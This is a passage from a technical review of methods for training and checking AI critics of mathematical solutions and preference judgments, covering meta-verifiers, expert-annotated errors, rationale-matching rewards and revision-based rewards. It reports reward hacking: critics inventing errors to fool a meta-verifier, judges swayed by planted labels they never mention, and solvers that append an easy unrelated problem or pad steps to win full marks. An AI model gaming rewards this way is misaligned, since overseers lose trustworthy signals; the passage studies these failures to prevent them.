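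The lowest score can override the majority because a fault can be real even if few critiques find it. If each critique has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, 16 independent critiques have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But more critiques also produce more false alarms. If 5% of critiques of a sound proof report an invented fault, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 56%.

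This is why the procedure needs both the majority vote and the threshold k. If the vote wrongly confirms one invented fault in ten, the chance that a sound proof has a confirmed invented fault drops to about 8%. Requiring two confirmed critiques reduces it to 0.3%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If the meta-verifier confirms a particular invented fault every time, more votes will not help.

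In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but give no figures.

### Whether a critic can fool the meta-verifier

The meta-verifier is also a language model, and its reward has the same flaw as the first critic's, because it depends on how well the meta-verifier predicts the experts' rating, regardless of the reasons it writes. If experts rated the first critic's critiques 0.85 on average, a meta-verifier that gave every critique 1 would receive an average reward of 0.85 without checking any of them. The critic also writes thousands of critiques during training, so it can learn which kinds of false objection the meta-verifier tends to accept.

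Shao and colleagues reply that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This is convincing for the critique of step 3, where the meta-verifier only has to check whether dividing by 2 requires x to be nonzero. It is less convincing when the reported error is a missing case or insufficient justification, because checking that may mean reading the whole proof. The reply also doesn't address errors that a critique misses.

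*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with 32 university graduates. On multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, participants were right 66.3% of the time when working alone, 82.5% when they first compared two other people's solutions, and 90.6% when they could also compare two critiques of those solutions. Part of this gain comes from combining more people's work. A majority vote among critiques that took about the same total effort was right 86.6% of the time, so the extra level of criticism added about four points.

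Language models gained much less. On MATH problems that they usually got wrong, the extra level raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 34.6% to 35.2% and that of Gemma 2 9B from 26.1% to 26.9%. When both solutions were wrong, Qwen reached the right answer only 1.6% of the time, even with the critiques. But Wen and colleagues had not trained these small models for the task, and both the people and the models had to answer the question, not decide whether a reported error was real. The experiment therefore offers only indirect evidence about a trained meta-verifier.

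A better judge makes exploitation less common but doesn't end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a language model judging whether each response met a list of criteria. The stronger of two judges agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time before training. During training, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met in medicine and 19–28% in science. These shares did not rise as training continued. If the same happened with mathematical critiques, the meta-verifier would remain useful as a reward, but its ratings would overstate the improvement.

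### Comparing reported errors with expert annotations

The meta-verifier's task becomes much easier if it can see what an expert found. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to annotate 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral problems. The experts marked and explained the first fatal error, which invalidates the proof, and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix.

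A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, then compares a critic's findings with these annotations, under instructions not to grade the proof again. A reported error counts as a match only if the critic names the same step, gives essentially the same reason and describes the proof accurately. Human experts agreed with the model's assessments 96.7% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can compare two descriptions of an error, but it doesn't show how well DeepSeek's meta-verifier works, because the meta-verifier has no expert annotations to use.

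Kong and colleagues tested eleven models as critics, scoring them first on their verdicts alone and then on how well their findings matched an expert's annotations. The average score for rejecting invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points, from about 57 to 45. This drop understates how often the critiques were deficient, because a correct rejection still earns 0.5 when its findings match the annotations poorly and 0.75 when they match fairly well. A 12.3-point drop on this scale means that between 43% and 86% of the correct rejections fell short of a full match. Not all of these contained invented errors, since a critic also loses credit for missing a minor error that the expert marked.

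The individual results resemble the trade-off that OpenAI found in 2024. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of invalid proofs, but its score fell by 2.9 points when the score also depended on its reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% and lost 18.2 points. Claude may have caught only the most obvious errors, which are also the easiest to describe.

The team then trained a 35-billion-parameter critic in two ways. A verdict-only reward raised its rejection accuracy from 51.6% to 67.3%, while a reward based on matching the experts' findings raised it to 72.1%. Acceptance accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 66% in both cases. Rewarding accurate findings seems to have improved the verdicts too, but the test contained only 94 proofs, so the gap between the two rewards is fewer than five proofs. Kong and colleagues compare these two critics only by verdict, so it is unclear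 whether the second also wrote better critiques.

The graded reward is more lenient toward invented errors than DeepSeek's product reward. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the example solution, and a critique that rightly rejects the solution for a wrong reason earns 0.5 under the graded reward and 0 under DeepSeek's. The table shows the GRPO advantages for two such groups of critiques. In group A, four critiques find the slip, two invent an error and two accept the solution. In group B, which might come from a weaker critic, one finds the slip, three invent an error and four accept the solution.

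| Critique | Group A, product reward | Group A, graded reward | Group B, product reward | Group B, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the slip in step 2 | +1 | +0.90 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Invents an error | −1 | −0.30 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Accepts the solution | −1 | −1.51 | −0.38 | −0.90 |

In group B, the graded reward reinforces critiques that invent errors, because they earn more than the group's average. Its partial credit helps when none of the eight critiques finds the slip. All eight would earn 0 under the product reward, so the critic would learn nothing, while the graded reward would still teach it to reject the solution. A team could start with partial credit and withdraw it once the critic regularly finds real errors.

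Having the critic point at the fault instead of describing it also makes its findings easier to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which applies DeepSeek's method to critics of images, compared written explanations with boxes drawn around the fault. Boxes worked substantially better when combined with separate training objectives for the verdict and the explanation. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a step number, which shows where the critic sees an error but not why.

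Kong and colleagues' finished critic accepts a proof only if eight separate critiques all accept it. This raised rejection accuracy from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered acceptance accuracy only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight critiques had been independent, acceptance accuracy would have dropped to about 19% (0.814⁸). The critic evidently repeats the same mistakes when it critiques a sound proof several times. DeepSeek's automatic labels could have the same problem, so the 0.3% rate of false labels calculated above is probably too low.

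### Errors that only look invented

Even experts can find it difficult to decide whether an error is invented. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined 20 cases in which GPT-5 rejected a proof that the dataset labeled correct. In nine, GPT-5 found a critical error that the annotators had missed. In another nine, it found a typo or a small, easily corrected error, and only two of the objections were nonsense. Smaller models rejected many more sound proofs without good reason.

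Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern but judged it differently. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and 94 of those rejections were due to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. So many of the errors that strong critics seem to invent are disagreements about how much detail a proof needs.

A training reward based on expert annotations counts any reported error missing from the annotations as false, at least up to the first fatal error. A critic therefore loses reward for finding a real error that the experts overlooked. DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks the proof directly and could give credit for finding such an error, but expert annotations are a more independent standard.

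### Restarting the solver before and after the flagged step

A solver can test a reported error without step annotations. It finishes the solution several times from just before the flagged step, then several times from just after it. If the flagged step caused the wrong answer, the solver should reach the known correct answer less often when it starts after that step.

In the earlier example solution, 12 of 16 completions from the end of step 1 reached x = 7, but only 2 of 16 from the end of step 2 did. A critic that flags step 2 therefore passes the test easily. If a critic flags step 3, the test compares completions from the ends of steps 2 and 3. The chance of success is already low at the end of step 2, so it will drop little or not at all.

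In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran this test on 800 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small solver. Their critic, FxAI-DM, reads a numbered solution and assigns each step a probability of being the first wrong one, without writing a critique. They compared its choices with random steps and with those of an ordinary language model built on the same 27-billion-parameter base. The solver made four attempts from each starting point.

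| How the step was chosen | Success rate from just before | Success rate from just after |
|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.133 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary language model | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| At random | 0.091 | 0.097 |

Including the step that FxAI-DM flagged cut the success rate roughly in half, while including a random step made almost no difference. This is good evidence that FxAI-DM tends to flag harmful steps. Its advantage over the ordinary model is less certain. On the 668 solutions where both models flagged a step, the success rate dropped by 0.016 more with FxAI-DM's step than with the ordinary model's (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.031).

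The test provides very little evidence about any single flag. Even if every solution had a 13.3% chance of success from just before the flagged step and a 6.9% chance from just after it, all four attempts from before the step would fail 57% of the time. All eight attempts, four from each side, would fail about 42% of the time, and the comparison would then provide no information. Detecting a drop from 13.3% to 6.9% on one solution by the usual statistical standards would take about 340 attempts from each side. That might be practical for auditing a few critiques, but not for rewarding every critique in a training run.

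More attempts would not show whether the critic's reason is right, because the test uses only the step number the critic reports. A step can also lower the success rate without being wrong, for example by starting a valid approach that the solver can't finish. The test otherwise has the same weaknesses as rollout labels, and it doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

Human labels support the result for FxAI-DM. The same critic scored 0.764 on ProcessBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ordinary model scored 0.696. The restart test is most useful for comparing critics over hundreds of solutions when no such labels exist.

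### Imitating critiques before verdict-only training

Checking critiques during reinforcement learning requires a meta-verifier or annotations. *Critique to Verify* (September 2025) instead tries to give the critic good example critiques to imitate before reinforcement learning starts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote these examples with access to the reference solution and instructions not to mention it. Yang, Guo and colleagues kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the outcome label. They trained their critics to imitate these critiques, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict.

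Filtering by verdict keeps any critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. Human reviewers checked 30 critiques from each of the researchers' two training sets, one for a 1.5-billion-parameter critic and one for a 7-billion-parameter critic. They judged 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of the other to be accurate, so about one in five critiques trained the critic on something false. Because the samples were small, the true share of accurate critiques could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

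An example in the paper shows that a critique can be right about the main fault and still contain an error. The problem asks for the smallest number of games among 16 teams such that, of any three teams, two have played each other. The critique correctly replaces the solver's answer of 65 with 56. But its approval of the solver's setup includes the false statement that the graph of games not played must contain no three teams without a connection. The graph must instead contain no three teams that are all connected to each other, because no two of those teams would have played each other.

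The critique also gives the right answer, which its author had seen in the reference solution. A critic trained on this critique will never be given one, so it may learn to give correct answers without working them out.

To see what imitation added, the researchers used each critic to weight the votes among 16 solutions to a problem. The table gives overall accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

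| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Critic trained by imitation only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Critic trained by imitation, then on verdicts | 58.2% | 63.0% |

With the smaller models, imitation alone did no better than counting votes, and all of the improvement came with the verdict-only reward. With the larger models, imitation accounted for 0.4 of the 1.2 points gained. When the system could decline to answer, it received 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and the average was multiplied by 100. Verdict training raised this score from 20.5 to 32.7 with the smaller critic, but only from 30.2 to 31.3 with the larger one.

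The imitation stage may still have helped. Before it, the base models almost never produced a usable critique and often just repeated their instructions, so a verdict-only reward would have had little to reinforce. But any training that taught the required format might have fixed this. The experiment includes no critic that learned the format from shorter or less informative critiques, so it can't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of learning to produce a readable verdict. Yang, Guo and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the critiques in the imitation data, but not of those the critics wrote after verdict-only training.

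## Making the verdict follow from the written critique

A critique can be free of invented errors and still not support its verdict. For the faulty solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 8, a critic might write:

> Step 1 expands the bracket correctly. Step 2 collects the terms in x. Step 3 correctly divides both sides by 2, and step 4 states the result. The solution is incorrect.

The verdict is right, so this output earns the full verdict-only reward. The critic may have worked out that x = 7 without writing it down, as frontier models increasingly can, or it may reject most solutions to problems like this one.

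The opposite mismatch can do more damage during training. If a critique identifies the error in step 2 but ends with the verdict "correct", it gets a reward of 0, and GRPO makes the whole output less likely, including the sentence that identified the error.

A critique can also support a verdict without having influenced it. Suppose a note above the solution says that a beginner wrote it, and the critic rejects the solution because of the note. The critique then explains that step 2 should give 2x = 14. Every sentence in the critique is true and the verdict follows from it, but the critic would also have rejected a correct solution with the same note. Researchers cannot detect this by reading one critique. They would have to compare the critic's verdicts with and without the note.

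In another case, the critic omits the critique and outputs only the word "incorrect". A reward based only on the verdict is the same with or without a critique, so the critic will keep writing critiques only if the reward also checks the format or if writing them helps it reach the right verdict.

### Training a critic to stop explaining

Xiong and colleagues removed the critique to find out how much it helped. They normally prompt the critic to analyze each step before judging it. In this experiment, they prompted it to judge directly and gave it a penalty of −1 whenever it did anything else. The critic stopped writing out its reasoning in fewer than 20 training steps.

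The critic was following the prompt, so this was not a spontaneous shortcut. But it shows how quickly reinforcement learning can remove a critique when leaving it out earns more reward. The table gives average ProcessBench scores for these critics and for a simpler critic trained by imitation to label steps.

| Critic | Imitation, no reasoning | Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | Reinforcement learning, with reasoning |
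|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.1 | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 35.7 | 47.9 | 60.5 |

Leaving out the reasoning lowered the larger critic's score by 12.6 points and the smaller one's by only 1.9. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's stronger reasoning ability. The smaller critic made most of its gain over imitation without writing any critique, so its verdicts seem to have depended very little on its written critiques.

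The larger critic's verdicts were clearly better with written reasoning, mainly because it found more errors. But this doesn't show that the reasons in any particular critique led to its verdict.

### Comparing a critic's reasons with a person's

One way to test a critique is to compare it with a human reviewer's explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 split the explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, and kept examples with three to seven points. The critic lists five reasons and then picks the better of two responses. Another model matches the critic's reasons with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a vague remark can't get credit for several.

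In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the human expert. o3 identified that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it gave three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini praised the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking any lengths, and it gave none of the expert's reasons.

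The results hardly depend on which model does the matching, since scores from two different models agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). But even the best critics recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, and some of the reasons they missed may be a matter of taste. The measure also doesn't test whether the verdict follows from the reasons, so a critic could recover all four points and still pick the wrong response.

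### Asking a second model to read the critique

Lai and colleagues instead had Gemini 3 Pro read the whole critique and compare it with a reference critique. On 53 critiques, Gemini's answers agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 = 0.90).

The weakness of this test is its reference explanations. Two of the three test sets had no human explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references after seeing which response people preferred. It then checked other models' critiques and its own against them. It judged the critiques unsound for fewer than 2% of its own correct choices on those two sets, the lowest rate of any model. That rate may be low partly because Gemini was comparing its critiques with its own explanations.

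Researchers could test for unsupported verdicts more directly by hiding the verdict and asking a second model which one the critique supports. This would catch the critique that approves all four steps and then rejects the solution, but not the critic that rejects a solution because of the note about a beginner, since its critique does support the verdict.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can test what influences a verdict by changing something that shouldn't matter. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between two responses and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each response a label, such as "written by a human expert in the field" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels.

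On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labeling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted the choice by 18 points. Gemini was usually less sensitive, but its choice of story shifted by 22 points when the labels "human" and "language model" were swapped. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

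Some of the other shifts were only three to seven points, a net change of three to seven pairs, which could be chance. The prompt also limits what can be concluded from explanations that don't mention the cue. The model had to give its choice before its reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. It was also told to explain why the chosen response was better, which invites comments on quality rather than an account of how it decided. The experiment is good evidence that explanations written after a verdict can hide its cause, but it doesn't test critics that write the critique first. It also can't reveal influences other than the planted cues.

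In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) edited one response to change an important fact about it, then checked whether the critique changed too. Before their training, a critic based on Llama 3.1 8B updated its assessment in 64.5% of 1,000 edited pairs and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0%. After training, the rates were 88.9% and 11.1%. The trained critic's critiques therefore follow the evidence more closely but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, may not reflect how the model decides.

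In a stricter test, researchers would edit the critique and have the critic write only the verdict. If the verdict stays "incorrect" after they replace the critic's objection to step 2 with approval, the verdict didn't depend on that objection. None of these studies ran this test.

### Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict

Three research groups changed the training itself, all using critics that choose between two responses. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two rewards:

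R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 if the critic picks the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise. R_rationale measures how well the critic's list of reasons matches the human one:

R_rationale = Σₖ P@k · I(k) / |R_h|

Here I(k) is 1 if the critic's k-th reason matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match, and |R_h| is the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons, a critic whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its second and fifth reasons match instead, it gets (1/2 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.23. The formula therefore encourages a critic to put its most important reasons first.

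However, an unmatched reason at the end of the list does not lower the reward, and the researchers did not limit the list's length during training. A critic could gain by adding guesses, as the critics trained by Wang, Wang and colleagues did under a similar reward.

The verdict factor in the product is essential. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the critic began giving verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. That reward didn't depend on the verdict, so the critic lost no reward by contradicting its critique.

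They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether critics notice subtle differences between responses, the product reward raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7% with the smaller model and from 84.9% to 87.1% with the larger one. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% with the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% with the larger one.

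The improvement in the critic's reasons carried over only partly to creative writing, a new subject labeled by different annotators. There, the critic recovered 23.9% of the human reasons before training, 16.8% after verdict-only training and 25.3% after training with the product. Training with the product mostly prevented a decline on creative writing, though it had produced a large gain on HelpSteer3.

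Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict reached for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually refers to a model that has a goal of its own and behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal. Their experiments measure poor reasons and provide no evidence of hidden goals or an intention to deceive.

### Rewarding only outputs that pass both checks

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, is stricter. It gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a second model judges the critique sound, and 0 otherwise. A critic that picks the right response for a poor reason therefore gets 0, the same as one that picks the wrong response.

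The references again came from Gemini 3 Pro. Using Gemini for every check during training would have been too expensive, so gpt-oss-120b, an open model, did the checking. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with proximal policy optimization, and trained comparison critics the same way, but with a reward based only on the verdict. The table shows how often a right verdict came with a critique that Gemini judged unsound.

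| Test set | 8B, verdict-only | 8B, R-Align | 14B, verdict-only | 14B, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25.9% | 21.7% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE-Preference | 47.4% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Unsound critiques became less common on every test set. Verdict accuracy rose by 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 with the larger critic, but changed by less than one point in every other case. The critiques therefore probably did not improve only because the critics had become better at reaching the correct verdict.

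Requiring both checks would also give GRPO a training signal when every verdict in a group is correct but only some of the critiques are sound, although Lai and colleagues used a different algorithm.

### Ranking critiques that reach the same verdict

DECERT, which Sun and colleagues introduced in October 2026, doesn't need a reference critique. It scores each critique from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

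- Soundness is whether the evidence supports the critique's claims and each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage is how many of the important differences between the responses the critique addresses. A model lists up to six such differences without seeing any critiques.
- Decision support is whether the claims that pass the checks are enough to justify the verdict.

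Decision support comes closest to measuring whether the verdict follows from the critique. The method gives each criterion a weight and a value from −1 (response B is better) to +1 (response A is better). For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a critique doesn't address a criterion, the method uses the value between −1 and +1 that is least favorable to the verdict.

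Suppose a critique shows that A is more correct, finds the responses equal in clarity and in following instructions, and doesn't mention completeness. In the worst case for the verdict "A", completeness favors B, and the weighted total is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, which rescales to (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. If the same critique ended in "B", the worst case would be that completeness favors A, giving a total of −0.40 − 0.20 = −0.60 and a score of only 0.20. A critique that contradicts its verdict therefore scores poorly even if every claim in it is true.

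The overall quality Q is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a critique with a zero on any of them gets zero overall. DECERT then combines Q with the verdict:

Total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and λ lies between 0 and 1, so a critique with a wrong verdict can never outscore one with a right verdict, however well written it is. With λ = 0.5, for example, the worst critique with a right verdict scores 0.67 and the best critique with a wrong verdict scores 0.33.

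For each of about 12,000 examples from HelpSteer3, Sun and colleagues collected three critiques from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If only some of the eight verdicts were right, they paired the highest-total critique with the lowest-total one. If all eight were right, they paired the highest-Q critique with the lowest-Q one, provided the gap was large enough. They discarded examples where all eight were wrong. This produced about 8,000 pairs, and in about 3,000 of them both critiques had the same right verdict.

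The critics first learned to imitate the best critiques. They then trained on the pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. On RM-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 63.3% when trained on the same data using verdicts alone, and Qwen3-8B reached 76.2%, compared with 73.5%. On JudgeBench, where a critic had to be right with the responses in both orders, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen.

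The critiques also improved on measures that training didn't use. The share of reasons containing a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The match score against the human reasons that Wang, Liu and colleagues had collected rose from 0.206 before training to 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 with them. DECERT wasn't trained on human reasons, so this is better evidence than a rise in its own quality score would be. Vague claims that one response was more correct were still common, at 25.1%.

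### What carries over to mathematical steps

RM-Bench and JudgeBench include mathematics problems, and the results there are less encouraging than the overall averages. Each result gives accuracy after training on verdicts alone, then accuracy after training on reasons too.

| Method and critic | RM-Bench, mathematics | JudgeBench, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Product reward, Qwen3-14B | 92.6% → 95.7% | 78.6% → 91.1% |
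| Product reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.9% → 95.5% | 82.1% → 82.1% |
| DECERT, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% → 60.9% | 53.6% → 51.8% |
| DECERT, Qwen3-8B | 69.8% → 70.9% | 64.3% → 64.3% |

Only Qwen3-14B improved substantially. These figures also measure whether critics choose the better of two responses. Critics can do this by solving the problem, so the figures may be weak evidence of whether they find wrong steps. None of the three studies trained a critic to locate errors in a solution.

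Rewarding both parts should still carry over to mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether the verdict follows from the critique. One real error is enough to make a solution's reasoning wrong, whereas comparing two essays involves weighing accuracy against clarity, so two people could accept the same reasons and choose differently. If the critic labels every step of a solution, a program can check whether the verdict agrees with the labels, or work out the verdict from them. The critique that approved all four steps could then not end in "incorrect".

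This would leave a smaller version of the same problem inside each step, because a critic could write that step 2 should give 2x = 14 and then label the step correct. The program must also account for exactly what the verdict refers to. In *ScalePRM*, the last line of a critique answers the question "Is the answer correct?", so a critic can flag a wrong step and still answer yes without contradicting itself if the flawed solution reached the right answer.

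Suitable references may also be easier to find, because judging whether a step is wrong depends less on taste than judging whether an advertisement is appealing. The expert annotations that Kong and colleagues collected for proofs are an example. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also partly ties the verdict to the critique, since it lowers a critique's rating if the score doesn't match the findings.

### Correcting mathematical critiques before training

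*ScalePRM* (December 2025) tackles inconsistent verdicts in the training data. Qwen3-32B writes a critique of a mathematical solution, looks for faults in its own critique, and then merges the two into a corrected version. The prompt for finding faults lists four kinds: missed errors, correct steps marked as wrong, right labels with wrong reasoning, and a final verdict that doesn't match the analysis of the steps. The prompt for merging requires the verdict to match the corrected analysis.

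A 14-billion-parameter critic trained on about 63,000 corrected critiques scored 62.1 on ProcessBench, while one trained on uncorrected critiques scored 59.8. Correction helped critics trained only on the labels, without explanations, almost as much, raising their score from 63.9 to 65.8. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better labels. The study doesn't report how often the correction fixed wrong reasoning or an inconsistent verdict, and a model checking its own critique can easily miss the same error twice.

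A method that ignores the explanations did better. The researchers collected 16 critiques of each solution, took a majority vote on every step and kept one critique whose labels matched the vote. The resulting critic scored 65.7 with explanations and 67.5 without them. Because matching labels don't guarantee good reasons, this method can still keep a critique that is right by luck.

*ScalePRM* also describes a mathematical counterpart to the planted labels. When Qwen3-32B knew the right answer, its critiques tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. Knowing the answer still helped overall, since critics trained on those critiques scored 63.2 with explanations, above the 59.8 from single critiques written without the answer.

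In later training, the researchers saw exploits by a solver, not the critic. They kept the critic fixed and used its verdicts to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B for its solutions. The solver learned to answer the given problem incorrectly and then append an unrelated problem it could solve. In one case, the right answer was 204, but the solver gave 2.5 and then added an easy matrix multiplication. The critic evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks. The solver's accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped the exploit by allowing only one answer and nothing after it.

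A verdict can therefore follow from a critique of the wrong problem. Adding step scores to the reward created another loophole. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the critic marked correct. A rejected solution with one wrong step out of five would earn 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32, but splitting the four correct steps into 19 would raise this to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. The solver learned to do this, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. Any reward that averages over a critic's comments would need protection against the same padding.

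### Whether an accurate verdict is enough

One objection to all this work is that the critique doesn't matter if the verdict is right. This is reasonable when only the verdict is used. Xiong and colleagues had a solver write one step at a time and replace any step that the critic rejected, with up to five attempts. This raised the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter solver on MATH-500 from 73.3% to 79.0%, although the solver never read a critique. Choosing the best of several finished answers also requires only the verdict.

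The case is weaker when a verdict becomes the reward for training another model. Lai and colleagues compared two critics, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two chose the preferred response about equally often, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons much more often. They then trained a Qwen3-8B model on general requests, using each critic's verdicts as the reward. The model improved with Qwen3-14B as its critic, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as its reward kept rising. Across the critics they tried, the trained model's performance correlated only weakly with the critic's accuracy on HelpSteer3 (r = 0.37), but strongly with how often the critic gave both a right verdict and a sound critique (r = 0.95). These correlations are rough because they tested only a handful of critics.

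*ScalePRM* found something similar in mathematics. The critic that gave labels without explanations scored slightly higher on ProcessBench but was less useful as a reward. Solvers trained with it averaged 44.1% on six problem sets, compared with 47.4% for solvers trained with the critic that explained its labels. With 16 attempts at each problem, the gap widened from 3.3 points to about 4.9. One likely reason is that a solver in training keeps producing new kinds of solutions, and a critic that relies on superficial features can misjudge them even if it is accurate on a fixed test.

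Someone who has to act on a critique needs more than an accurate verdict. A student who reads that all four steps are fine but the solution is wrong can't tell what to correct. A critique written to fit the verdict also makes it harder for a teacher to decide whether to overrule the critic, because it may sound just as convincing when the verdict is wrong.

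## Rewarding critiques by whether they lead to better revisions

If a critique is useful, a solver that reads it should write a better solution. Several research groups have turned this idea into a training reward, called the refinement reward. The solver receives the problem, its own solution and the critique, and writes one or more revisions. A program compares their final answers with the known answer, and the critique's reward is the fraction of revisions that are correct, so nobody has to judge the critique itself.

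Suppose the solver revises its faulty solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 8 eight times after each of four critiques, with these invented results:

| Critique | Right revisions | Verdict-only reward | Refinement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the slip in step 2 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Contains only the word "incorrect" | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Rejects the solution for dividing by 2 in step 3 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
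| Accepts the solution | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement reward is highest for a critique that finds the actual mistake. A critique that invents an error earns less than one that says only "incorrect", because the invented error sends the solver to the wrong step.

This penalty depends on the solver acting on the critique. If the solver ignores a false objection and finds the real error, the critique is still rewarded. When the original solution is correct, any critique that leaves the answer unchanged gets the full reward, however little it checked.

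### When revisions are the only reward

Xie and colleagues used this reward for CTRL, their critic of computer code. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. On a set of competition problems, the solver alone succeeded 7.88% of the time. With a critic trained only by imitation, revision fixed 3.52% of all the programs but broke 3.03%. After reinforcement learning, revision fixed 4.73% and broke only 0.85%, raising the success rate to 11.76%.

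The critic's verdicts improved much less. Averaged over passing and failing programs, its F1 score rose from 61.19 to 68.55 with imitation, but only to 69.10 with reinforcement learning. The latter increase combined a gain of 3.8 points on one class with a loss of 2.4 on the other.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a similar conflict in mathematics. They trained a solver to follow critiques faithfully, froze it, and then trained a critic on grade-school problems. Both started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They compared three rewards based on the solver's revision:

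- The correct-revision reward is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The change reward is the revision's correctness minus the original's, so it is 1 for a repaired solution, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise.
- The correction reward is 1.0 for repairing a wrong solution, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

With the correct-revision and change rewards, the critic learned to discourage changes. The solver broke fewer correct solutions but became little better at fixing wrong ones. With the correction reward, the critic encouraged changes, so the solver fixed more wrong solutions but kept breaking correct ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one class of solutions and worsened them on the other. The evidence is training curves for one small model, without exact figures.

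It makes sense that the correct-revision and change rewards had the same effect. The change reward subtracts the original solution's correctness, which is the same for every critique of that solution, so the subtraction never changes which critique scores higher.

The correction reward could produce the opposite habit. Suppose the solver keeps its answer when the critic accepts it. When the critic rejects it, the solver repairs 30% of wrong solutions and spoils 50% of right ones. If a solution has a chance c of being right, the correct-revision reward averages c for accepting and 0.5c + 0.3(1 − c) for rejecting, so rejecting earns more only if c is below 37.5%. Under the correction reward, the averages are 0.2c and 0.1c + 0.3(1 − c), so rejecting earns more whenever c is below 75%.

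The solver in this experiment got about 66% of the grade-school test problems right. At that accuracy and with the assumed repair rates, a critic that couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones would accept every solution under the correct-revision reward and reject every solution under the correction reward.

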